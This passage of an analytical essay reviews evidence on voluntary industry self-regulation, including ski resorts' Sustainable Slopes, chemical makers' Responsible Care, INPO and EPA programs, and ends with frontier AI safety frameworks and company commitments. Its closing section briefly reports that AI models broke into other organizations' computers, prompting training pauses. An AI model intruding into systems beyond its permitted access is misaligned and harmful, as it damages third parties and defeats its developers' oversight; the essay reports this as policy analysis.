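The criticism reached the industry. In 2005 NSAA was considering a tier system in which a resort could reach gold status by winning an environmental award two years in a row, meeting a green building standard or getting third-party certification. SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* quotes Auden Schendler, the environmental director of the Aspen Skiing Company, who hoped that resorts would be embarrassed not to be at a higher level. Aspen had already adopted the ISO 14001 standard, which involves outside audits, and Schendler wanted a special tier for companies that did the same, though Aspen would have been its only member at the time.

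Others in the industry thought a trade association shouldn't have to police its own members. Even Rocky Smith of Colorado Wild, the group behind the scorecard, accepted that NSAA could not do much enforcement. An association that depends on its members' dues has a financial reason not to expel them.

### The ski areas' Climate Challenge

In 2011 NSAA started a second program, the Climate Challenge, which shares its name with the electric utilities' program of the 1990s. It requires more than the charter does. A participating ski area has to inventory its greenhouse gas emissions, set a target, reduce its emissions and report the results every year. For an upfront fee of $2,000, it gets software and help from consultants.

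Eight resorts joined the Climate Challenge in its first year and another ten in 2012, together a small fraction of the charter's members. SAM Magazine's *A Critical Look at the Climate Challenge* describes many of their goals as modest. One resort aimed to cut its emissions by 3 percent by 2020. In Utah, Alta aimed for 10 percent by 2020 and Canyons for 15 percent by 2017.

Some of the first members were already doing what the program asked. Alta had been measuring its emissions since 2009, and its sustainability coordinator said this made the first year fairly easy. Park City had been paying for energy projects since 2005. These resorts may have benefited from a common reporting method, but their later reductions are weak evidence that the program reduced emissions.

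The *Sustainable Slope Lighting Handbook* puts the participants' savings between 2011 and 2018 at about 252,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide. By 2018, their emissions from fuel and purchased electricity were about 167,000 tons. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the savings accumulated over several years. The savings also include renewable energy credits, which let a resort claim clean power that someone else generated.

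In *Case Study on Developing a Comprehensive Voluntary Environmental Performance and Process Standard*, Foster (2021) criticizes this accounting. Resorts choose their own targets with no minimum, and they can count offsets and credits without clearly separating them from cuts in their own emissions. They also don't have to report emissions per visitor, which would make it easier to compare a busy winter with a quiet one. Foster designed a competing standard for Jackson Hole, one of the first eight members, so he isn't neutral, but these are real weaknesses. He also acknowledges that emissions per visitor at his own resort had fallen partly because there were more visitors.

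### Badges and the lack of newer studies

NSAA revised Sustainable Slopes in 2020. A ski area can now earn badges in up to ten areas, such as climate change, by sending NSAA documents that show what it has done. It can renew them every two years. This is a clear improvement on requiring only a signature, though NSAA checks the documents itself and a ski area can endorse the charter without earning any badges.

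More than 200 American ski areas have now signed the charter, according to NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*. Endorsers can use the program's artwork and apply for grants for environmental projects. Only endorsers can get the grants, and the original charter offered no such benefit.

Few studies have examined whether any of this has worked. Little and Needham (2011) list only one study of ski areas' environmental performance published after 2006, Darnall and Sides (2008), which pooled the results of earlier work on several programs. Erme Catino, who wrote SAM Magazine's article on the Climate Challenge, had also surveyed resorts for a master's thesis. The resorts reported taking an average of about 31 of the charter's 38 possible actions. While 87 percent said they had audited their energy use, only 67 percent said they had an energy management plan. The resorts volunteered for the survey and reported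 their own actions, and the results include no comparison with non-members.

Studies that compare members with non-members using data from after 2005 are hard to find. The badges could make such a study more informative, because they separate ski areas that submit evidence from those that only sign. But nearly every large resort may have joined by now, which would leave few similar non-members to compare them with.

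## Responsible Care, a program that did follow a disaster

The programs described so far began without a disaster, and most of them seem to have achieved little. Unless programs that did follow a disaster achieved more, this does not support the claim that self-regulation needs one. If those programs were just as weak, the cause is probably something else, such as a lack of penalties.

Responsible Care is a good case for checking this. The American chemical industry adopted it after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, and its members report their releases to the same public inventory that researchers used to study 33/50. Researchers have also examined its effect on accidents, which are more closely related to the disaster than reported releases are.

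### What the industry promised

Bhopal and other well-publicized accidents damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

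The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the program in October 1989. They wanted a better image and expected stricter regulation after Bhopal and the leak at Institute, West Virginia. Because the disaster and the threat of regulation came at the same time, it is hard to say which prompted the program. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considers untrustworthy or unsafe. A disaster can quickly give an industry that reputation, but presumably other things can too.

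Companies could choose whether to belong to the association, but every member had to adopt Responsible Care. The program had ten principles and six codes. The codes contained more than 100 management practices and covered pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, the safe use of products, and emergency planning with local communities. They specified what procedures and staff companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

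Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association relied mainly on the embarrassment of executives who had to face their peers at meetings when their companies lagged.

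Companies were also supposed to tell the public about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, called 192 participating plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers looked at a company's management systems and did not check whether it obeyed the law. When the consumer organization repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

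Despite these weaknesses, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the program by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, and other industries, such as pulp and paper, had copied it.

### Whether members cut their pollution faster

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

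Big plants usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of each size and branch of the industry would normally release, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They scored each plant by how far its actual releases were above or below this estimate, then tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members' after 1990, accounting for differences in size, visibility and starting pollution.

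Members polluted more than other companies in the same sector, which fits the theory that heavy polluters join to hide their records. But many had probably joined the association before Responsible Care existed, so their pollution doesn't show that the program attracted polluters.

In the simplest model, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is about the typical spread among comparable plants. When King and Lenox added a fixed term for each company, the gap grew to 0.070 but was no longer significant. The second estimate is very imprecise because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox sensibly emphasize the absence of a benefit more than the possible harm.

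King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the program began. After 1990, non-member companies' yearly cuts in total releases grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. They conclude that members were improving no faster than before. But their estimates for individual plants don't quite support this. Members' plants may well have sped up, though by less than other plants. Depending on the model, yearly cuts grew by about 6 or 11 points at members' plants, compared with 13 or 19 at other plants.

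The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the program helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its effect. The public inventory of toxic releases, whose first figures came out in 1989, may also have contributed. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

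### A second study of pollution

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox had not dealt properly with self-selection. A company might join because it was struggling to cut its pollution and wanted help, in which case its slow progress would be weak evidence about the program. They also distrusted some of the data behind King and Lenox's estimates of plant size. Each plant reports to the inventory the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

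Their solution was to predict each company's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a New Jersey plant because of local political pressure. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if pollution in Louisiana changes when Dow is more likely to join, the program is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to all its plants.

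They used data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The estimated effect of membership ranged from a 2 percent cut to a 12 percent increase, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. They found a statistically significant reduction at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

However, in their analysis of the full sample they also used a company's membership in the previous year to predict its membership in the current one. Past membership is a very good predictor, but a company's reasons for belonging were presumably the same in both years. The correction for self-selection may therefore have been weaker than it looks.

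In 2013, the two researchers found a worse result in a larger sample of 3,278 plants. To estimate the effect of membership for the full sample, they now used whether a company had belonged to the association before the program began and how common membership was in its branch of the industry. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, equal to about four years of the industry's normal decline. It raised pollution per employee by about 15 percent, more than the highest value in the earlier range.

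Members may have made less effort after joining, but the estimate changes too much with the sample and method to be a reliable measure of harm. The only finding the studies share is that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce its members' pollution. The evidence for 33/50 is somewhat better, even though it comes from the same inventory and many of the same years.

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care had a poor result because chemical companies shared only a reputation, which a trade association can protect with public relations as well as by reducing pollution. Fishermen, by contrast, lose their own catch if they overfish.

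### Whether members had fewer accidents

Because Bhopal was an accident, it may have made companies more afraid about safety than about routine pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital.

Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, but they may have been more dangerous to begin with. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic releases that came from hazardous air pollutants. The law required companies with a high share to cut those pollutants, so joining a program that also called for cuts cost them little extra. The researchers argue that the share should not otherwise affect accidents, because the equipment that captures air pollution is separate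 from the equipment that keeps workers safe.

Responsible Care reduced serious accidents at members' plants by an estimated 69 percent. The figures below are accidents per 100 plants per year.

| Type of accident | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated without the program | Members, estimated with the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All serious accidents | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
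| Accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

These estimates are hard to take at face value. They imply that without the program, members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members. The first two rows also can't both be right, because accidents related to the codes or to chemical processes are a subset of all serious accidents and cannot be more frequent. These problems probably arise because the estimates are very imprecise. The first two effects are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant.

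When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants per year. This estimate is easier to believe, although matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in these years, but nobody knows how many.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a reasonable explanation for why the program might have worked better for accidents than for pollution. An accident costs a company money through lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Workers also want to avoid getting hurt. But cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company could release them without paying for the damage.

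The benefit may not have lasted. Using a similar model for 1995 to 2010, Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the program worked mainly in its early years or that other companies caught up. A 1992 federal safety standard for chemical processes, which applied to members and non-members, may have helped those companies catch up. The fear that Bhopal caused may also have faded. However, the earlier estimates are so uncertain that the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

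This is the best evidence in Responsible Care's record that disasters improve self-regulation. The improvement, if it was real, came soon after the disaster and concerned the kind of harm the disaster had caused.

### What changed with third-party certification

By the time the association overhauled the program in 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original program, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to a preliminary draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Companies that followed the codes were therefore no longer going far beyond what the law required.

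The most important change was third-party certification, which became mandatory in 2005. Independent auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. Companies must renew their certificates every three years, and they can certify to either the association's own management system or a version that also satisfies ISO 14001. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a government report that credits his research with Lenox for helping to improve the program.

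Certification did not measurably improve the results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of the 2013 draft, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

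The 2013 draft reported that certification reduced emissions. Li and colleagues relied on that result in 2014 to argue that certification helps where a program is failing, as Responsible Care was on pollution, but adds little where the program is already working. The published article no longer included the finding, so their argument lost its main support.

The results may have been disappointing because auditors check whether a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, and a company can have an excellent system but modest goals. Timing could also have hidden an effect, because some members did not finish their first certification until two years after the requirement began.

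These studies don't show that outside checks are useless. King and Lenox had proposed that well-informed outsiders both examine companies and be able to penalize them. The association brought in outside examiners, but they checked management systems, and a company could pass without meeting any emissions target.

### The nuclear industry's version

The program usually cited as a success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition among them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," also backed INPO. INPO had twice shown the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A plant's INPO rating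 can also affect its insurance premiums. But INPO's effect is harder to estimate than that of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a program at the same time, researchers have no similar non-members for comparison. Some of the improvement that Rees credits to INPO may therefore be due to the regulator.

If Rees is right about INPO, comparing it with Responsible Care shows that a disaster is not enough to make self-regulation work, since the program that followed Bhopal did not noticeably reduce its members' pollution. Both programs followed a disaster, so the comparison can't show whether one is necessary. It also can't show which of INPO's advantages mattered most, because the regulator, the insurers, the small membership and the limited competition were all present at once.

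The two programs may also be more alike than they look. Rees wrote about reactor safety, while Responsible Care's clearest failure concerns routine pollution. Responsible Care may also have had some success, at least for a while, in reducing accidents, which are a closer match to reactor safety. But its members had a motive besides fear, because an accident would have cost them money whether or not the public still remembered Bhopal.

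## What separates the programs that worked from those that did not

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a powerful regulator behind it, insurers that used its ratings, and only a few members. To find out which of these advantages matter, researchers have compared many programs or looked for one program in which a single cause stands out. They have found more evidence that programs benefit from outside checks and government pressure than from a founding disaster, but most of the measured effects are small and the comparisons are weaker than they look.

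### Pooled studies

Studies disagree about whether voluntary programs work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list five that found such programs effective and six that found no benefit or even harm, so counting studies doesn't settle much. A meta-analysis combines the effects that many studies measured and can test whether some kinds of program do better than others.

Darnall and Sides (2008) combined nine studies covering more than 30,000 firms. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, firms outside the programs performed 7.7 percent better than members. In programs whose members monitored themselves, the gap was 24 percent. Programs with outside certification must have done considerably better for the overall gap to be so small. Darnall blamed free-riding by members that nobody checked. She also blamed weak goals, since a firm can do everything a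 program asks and still do less than an outside firm that set itself a harder target.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Darnall and Sides combined measures as different as pollution, recycling and time out of compliance with the law. The contrast between certified and self-monitored programs may also depend on a single program. EPOnline names five programs as examples, including 33/50 and Sustainable Slopes, and describes only ISO 14001 as externally regulated. If ISO 14001 makes up most of the certified group, some feature of it other than certification could explain the result.

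Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, used 103 studies of 23 programs to test whether results depend on governance quality, meaning how rigorous a program's internal rules and institutions are. They found that better-governed programs did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. If that is right, firms may have a business reason to join a strict program even when nobody forces them to. Li (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, reached a similar conclusion in a separate meta-analysis, arguing that program design can explain why twenty years of studies produced conflicting results.

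Program design can't fully explain why results differ, because researchers also disagree about individual programs. Some studies of 33/50 found significant cuts and others found no effect, even though they all examined the same rules.

Pooling studies also can't correct a flaw they share. Suppose that strict programs attract firms that were already improving, while lax programs attract firms with something to hide. Members of the strict programs would do better even if no program changed anything, and adding more studies would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The comparison is also limited because governance quality varies mostly between programs, so Flankova and colleagues had only about 23 cases to compare, however many studies there were of each.

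Errors in shared data cause similar trouble. In a draft of *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) report that the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) mislabels many chemicals. The Clean Air Act covers all 17 chemicals in the 33/50 program, but the TRI flags only two of them as covered. A researcher who used those flags to exclude regulated chemicals would have kept the other 15 and might have credited a voluntary program with the effects of the law. Averaging across studies won't remove an error like this if many of them use the same database.

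### Third-party verification

ISO 14001 is the most studied program with outside audits. A facility has to identify its effects on the environment, set goals for reducing them, check its progress and correct any shortfalls. An auditor then confirms that this management system meets the standard.

Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* studied thousands of American manufacturing facilities and found that ISO 14001 attracted companies with better environmental performance, and that they improved further after adopting it. Evaluations of programs that, unlike ISO 14001, lacked verification had found neither effect, so Toffel suggests that verification may be necessary. He also warns that the size and significance of his results varied a lot with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

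His finding about who joined may be the more important of the two. Companies that had recently faced enforcement actions were more likely to join 33/50, and members of Responsible Care polluted more than other companies in their sector. An audit gives such companies a reason to stay away. Customers can then learn something useful from the certificate even if earning it changed nothing inside the plant. However, Coglianese and Nash cite research finding that firms that adopted ISO 14001 tended to be larger polluters. Both findings could be true if these firms release a lot in total but little for their size.

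The improvement after joining seems to be small. Besides the extra week in compliance, Potoski and Prakash found some reduction in toxic releases, which they called "not a very large improvement" and hard to interpret.

Responsible Care offers a cleaner test of verification than comparing ISO 14001 with other programs, which differ in many other ways. Responsible Care added certification in 2005, and researchers found no measurable improvement in pollution or accidents. Auditors in both Responsible Care and ISO 14001 looked mainly at management systems, so perhaps we shouldn't expect much from either program's audits.

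In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a plant hires an outside auditor to find where it is breaking environmental law, then works with the government on a plan to comply. When it completes the plan, it earns a certificate and two years without inspections. Larger, dirtier plants with a history of fines were the most likely to join. After the two years ended, members were as likely to be fined as non-members. The program may have done nothing, or plants with bad records may have caught up with other plants.

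Research on labels for environmentally friendly products is no more encouraging. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of "Sustainable" Certification*, a review from the research institute Resources for the Future, found 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found benefits. Outside verification may well help, but its clearest effect seems to be on which firms join.

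### Regulatory threat

The EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, companies that plate and coat metal parts, is a good test of whether a regulatory threat makes a voluntary program work. A rule first proposed in 1995 threatened the industry with strict new wastewater limits, and in 1998 the EPA and several trade associations launched the program.

The program also had clearer goals than most. By 2002, members were supposed to cut their organic toxic releases by 90 percent, their water use by 50 percent and their energy use by 25 percent from 1992 levels. The program had four other goals, three of them numerical. A separate resource center surveyed members every year and let each one compare its results with the others', but it did not share figures for identifiable facilities with the EPA. About 550 facilities eventually joined.

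Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, studied air emissions at 201 metal finishing facilities. Total emissions fell by 52 percent between 1995 and 2003, but emissions from members of the voluntary program fell by only 7 percent. Members had started with less than a quarter of non-members' average emissions, so they may have had less left to cut. After adjusting for such differences, Brouhle and colleagues found that the facilities most likely to join made somewhat larger cuts, but the result was statistically weak and sensitive to small changes in the model.

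The threat of regulation was associated with pollution cuts at members and non-members alike, which makes sense because the rule would have applied to both. This complicates Coglianese and Nash's conclusion that voluntary programs work best under a threat. If the threat itself reduces pollution, a program running at the same time may get credit for cuts it didn't cause.

One of the study's measures of the threat, however, is the change in the share of a facility's releases that came from chemicals the rule might cover. A facility that cuts those chemicals lowers both this share and its total emissions, so part of the association may be arithmetic.

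Later results were a little better for the program. In the published version of the study, members did no better than non-members at first but made more progress in the program's later years, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* by Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), two of whom co-wrote the study. Coglianese and Nash cite another study in which most of the gains came before the program started and only water discharges kept falling throughout. The threatened rule was about wastewater, so we would expect this pattern if the threat caused much of the improvement.

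In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule. Their trade association called this "the achievement of a generation." It is unclear whether the program helped them win the exemption. If it did, the facilities that had stayed out of the program benefited as much as those that had joined, which is the free-riding Lenox describes.

The government must also be able to carry out its threat. Mexican regulators tried a voluntary program with leather tanneries because they could not enforce mandatory rules, and the same weaknesses undermined the program. Chile had more success with negotiated agreements, and Coglianese and Nash report that researchers attribute this partly to its relatively strong environmental regulation. But the Chilean agreements also had clear deadlines, penalties and monitoring by trade associations, so regulation may not be the only reason they worked better.

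### Attention from the regulator

Companies may also respond to a regulator that singles them out without making a specific threat. Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the TRI and wanted to improve its image. In September 2007 its environmental agency invited 100 of the state's biggest emitters to join a program called Tox-Minus and gave them a month to reply. Members chose their own five-year goals and reported their progress every year. In return they got publicity and technical help.

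Forty-four of the 100 accepted, and nine facilities joined without a formal invitation. Griffiths and colleagues could therefore separate the effect of joining from the effect of being invited. Stripped down, their model is:

change in emissions = *a* + *j* × joined + *v* × invited + *b* × (joined and invited) + other measured influences + chance

If emissions fell because facilities joined, they should have fallen more at the facilities that joined, making *j* or *b* negative. If emissions fell because of the agency's attention, *v* should be negative even though more than half of the invited facilities declined.

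In their first comparison, Griffiths and colleagues found that facilities invited to join Ohio's program reduced their annual air emissions by about 831,000 pounds more than other facilities between 2003 and 2012. Once the model accounted for the invitation, joining the program made no significant difference. They suggest that attention from the agency caused the reductions. The companies may have reasoned that if Ohio couldn't improve its ranking with a voluntary program, the state would write rules instead, though the recruitment materials contained no such threat.

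The result depends on measuring emissions in pounds. When Griffiths and colleagues compared percentage changes, the difference between invited and uninvited facilities could easily have been chance. Ohio invited facilities because their emissions were high, so the invited facilities would have cut more pounds than the others even if every facility had cut by the same percentage. Innes and Sam's estimate for 33/50 has the same weakness.

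Griffiths and colleagues also matched members with similar non-members, which should reduce this problem. They still conclude that an invitation significantly lowered emissions in absolute terms, whether or not the facility joined. But in 2003 the average member emitted about a quarter more than the average matched non-member. They also found that members made significantly larger cuts than non-members in chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, so joining may have mattered for the pollution that regulators were already watching.

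A letter from a regulator plausibly gets a plant manager's attention. The Ohio data give this some support, but not enough to show that the invitation had a larger effect than the program.

### State pollution-prevention programs

In all the programs discussed so far, firms chose whether to join. A plant can't choose whether its state starts a program, except by moving, so studying state programs avoids much of the self-selection problem.

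Twenty-seven states had set up pollution-prevention programs by 1990, and nearly all the rest followed soon after. Most of the programs offer technical advice, and some add seminars, grants or awards. Many states also charge fees for filing Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports or penalize companies that don't file. These parts of the programs are compulsory, but none requires a plant to pollute less.

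Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The impact of voluntary programs on polluting behavior*, estimate that the state programs reduced the average facility's annual toxic releases by 11 to 15 percent. They followed 6,486 factories from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the effect from the different dates on which states adopted their programs. This is one of the better results for anything resembling a voluntary program.

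The effect depended on which measures a state used and which chemicals a plant released. Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that were not already subject to pollution standards, perhaps because plants had already worked out how to control the others. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. The result for fees and penalties is better evidence for outside checks than a comparison of ISO 14001 with other programs, because it comes from the same plants under the same state programs.

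Know-how also seems to have spread between states. A plant's releases fell when more of the plants in its industry in other states had access to advice or training, and being in the same industry mattered more than being in a neighboring state. If voluntary programs spread knowledge in the same way, non-members improve too, and comparing members with non-members understates the programs' effect.

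The main weakness is the timing of the data. The series starts in 1988, and 61 percent of the factories were in states that had adopted a program by the end of 1989, so most factories had little or no data from before their state's program. States that adopted programs after 1990 have a longer pre-program record, and Bui and Kapon found no significant direct effect there. They suggest that plants in these states had already learned what they needed from plants elsewhere. Consistent with this, the estimated spillovers were nearly twice as large in these states as in the early ones. But this explanation makes the theory hard to disprove, since it can account for either a program's success or its failure.

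Bui and Kapon also looked only at plants that reported in every year from 1988 to 2003, about a third of the available records. This leaves out plants that closed and plants that cut their use of toxic chemicals so much that they no longer had to report. The second group may include the programs' biggest successes.

### Why demanding programs stay small

A strict program can greatly improve its members' practices and still do little for the environment if hardly any firms join. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox" in which the programs that offer the greatest benefits tend to attract the fewest members. Government agencies are reluctant to give valuable rewards freely, so they set demanding entry requirements, and most firms decide not to bother. Programs that are easy to join attract more firms but change their behavior less.

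Companies had to do little to join 33/50, and Davies and Mazurek attributed its high participation to this in a 1996 review. The EPA tried to continue the program with stricter entry criteria but failed.

Performance Track, the EPA's flagship program, was fairly demanding. Facilities had to make several commitments beyond what the law required. In exchange, they got looser hazardous waste rules and low priority for routine inspections. But few facilities joined, and members that answered a survey considered the rewards quite small.

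Results were disappointing even among the select group admitted to Performance Track. The EPA's Inspector General found that many members did not meet their commitments, and that some had more regulatory violations or higher toxic releases than the average for their sector. The program is usually cited as an example of how demanding programs attract few firms, but it also shows that strict entry requirements don't guarantee good results if members can miss their commitments after joining.

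Self-selection also means that a demanding program can have impressive members but little effect on their performance. Researchers found that Performance Track members differed from non-members in how much their managers supported joining and how closely they tied the organization's identity to environmental excellence. The members would probably have done fairly well without the program.

Under Project XL, the EPA negotiated exemptions from regulation with individual companies that could show superior environmental performance in other ways. The agency never clearly defined "superior," and agreements took more than 20 months to negotiate on average. Having to spend almost two years finding out what the standard was may have deterred companies that were willing to meet a high one. The EPA stopped accepting proposals in 2003.

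The paradox doesn't always hold, however. Energy Star's product label attracted some 16,000 businesses, probably because consumers value it. For years, though, the government let manufacturers certify their own products and did not set clear standards for the label. It tightened the certification procedures after the Inspector General and congressional auditors criticized them. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) points out that strict standards raise the cost of joining but also affect a program's legitimacy and effectiveness. If customers or regulators trust a strict program more, some firms will join because it is strict.

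The number of members also matters less when a few firms cause most of the harm. A few hundred large companies produced most of the releases that 33/50 targeted, and a strict program that attracted most of them could have done more good than a lax one with thousands of small members. INPO's few members were the companies that ran the reactors. Coglianese and Nash's argument is strongest when pollution comes from hundreds of thousands of facilities, as it did for Performance Track.

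### Founding disasters and outside checks

Two of the candidate causes are easy to compare across the main programs: whether a disaster prompted the program, and whether members had to undergo outside checks. Responsible Care appears twice because it added certification in 2005.

| | No required outside check | Required outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Began after a disaster** | Responsible Care before 2005: no clear cut in pollution, possibly fewer accidents | INPO: large safety improvements, according to Rees; Responsible Care from 2005: no further improvement found |
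| **Began without a disaster** | 33/50: probably a modest effect; Climate Leaders: effect unknown; Climate Challenge: possible effect among early joiners; Climate Wise: little or no effect; 1605(b) registry: mixed results; Sustainable Slopes: better only at saving resources; Strategic Goals Program: weak and perhaps delayed effect; Tox-Minus: unclear effect of joining | ISO 14001: small improvements |

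A few placements are debatable. INPO belongs to the nuclear industry, so its inspectors are independent of the company they inspect but not of the industry. The EPA reviewed most Climate Leaders members itself, though some chose third-party verification. Performance Track began without a disaster, but the EPA's screening of applicants puts it somewhere between the two columns. The table omits the state programs because plants didn't join them, and Mexico's Clean Industry Program because it is unclear whether an accident prompted it.

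Among the programs without required checks, a founding disaster doesn't seem to have helped much. Responsible Care, which was founded after a disaster, did no better at reducing pollution than the programs below it in the table, and probably worse than 33/50. Among the programs that began without a disaster, ISO 14001, which requires outside checks, has a somewhat better record than most of the unchecked ones. So outside checks look more important than a founding disaster, and ISO 14001 shows that an industry can accept them without one.

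Responsible Care's certification is the main evidence against the idea that outside checks separate the programs that worked from those that did not. Responsible Care is the only program that started without such checks and later added them, and researchers found no improvement. Checks may matter only if failing one has consequences. A nuclear plant could suffer for a poor INPO rating, whereas Responsible Care's auditors looked mainly at management systems. This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on INPO, whose own effect is uncertain.

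The top row contains only two programs, and without INPO it would contain no clear success. The programs also differ in their industry, number of members, rewards and how seriously members took the threat of regulation. With about ten programs and at least that many differences between them, several explanations fit the results equally well. The results also aren't comparable, because researchers measured toxic releases for some programs, energy spending for others, and an environmental group's grades for Sustainable Slopes. A poor evaluation can also make a program look less effective in the table than it was.

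Disasters and strict checks may not be separate causes of a program's success. Utilities might never have let INPO inspect them if Three Mile Island hadn't frightened them. If disasters work partly by making firms willing to accept strict checks, treating the two as competing explanations will understate the importance of disasters. ISO 14001 shows that firms will accept audits without a disaster, but those audits are much easier to pass than an inspection that could end in a shutdown.

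The choice of cases probably makes disasters look more important than they are. Scholars study INPO because it seems to have worked. They are less likely to write a book about an industry that promised to reform after an accident and then lost interest, and nobody knows how many such industries are missing from the top row.

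## Frontier AI safety frameworks and how far they have been kept

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also regulate themselves. Each publishes a frontier AI safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. No AI disaster had happened by then, so the frameworks began as non-crisis programs.

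Since then Anthropic has withdrawn its most demanding promise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have paused training at real cost. Most of the pauses came after the companies' models broke into other organizations' computers.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people probe their models for dangers before release (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

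The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so on a strict reading it didn't apply to anything the companies were selling at the time. The September version covered models more powerful than a company's own best. Neither created a way to monitor what companies did, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

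The next round of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Many published close to the deadline. Wildeford wrote from Paris, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were releasing frameworks, while Google DeepMind was updating an earlier one.

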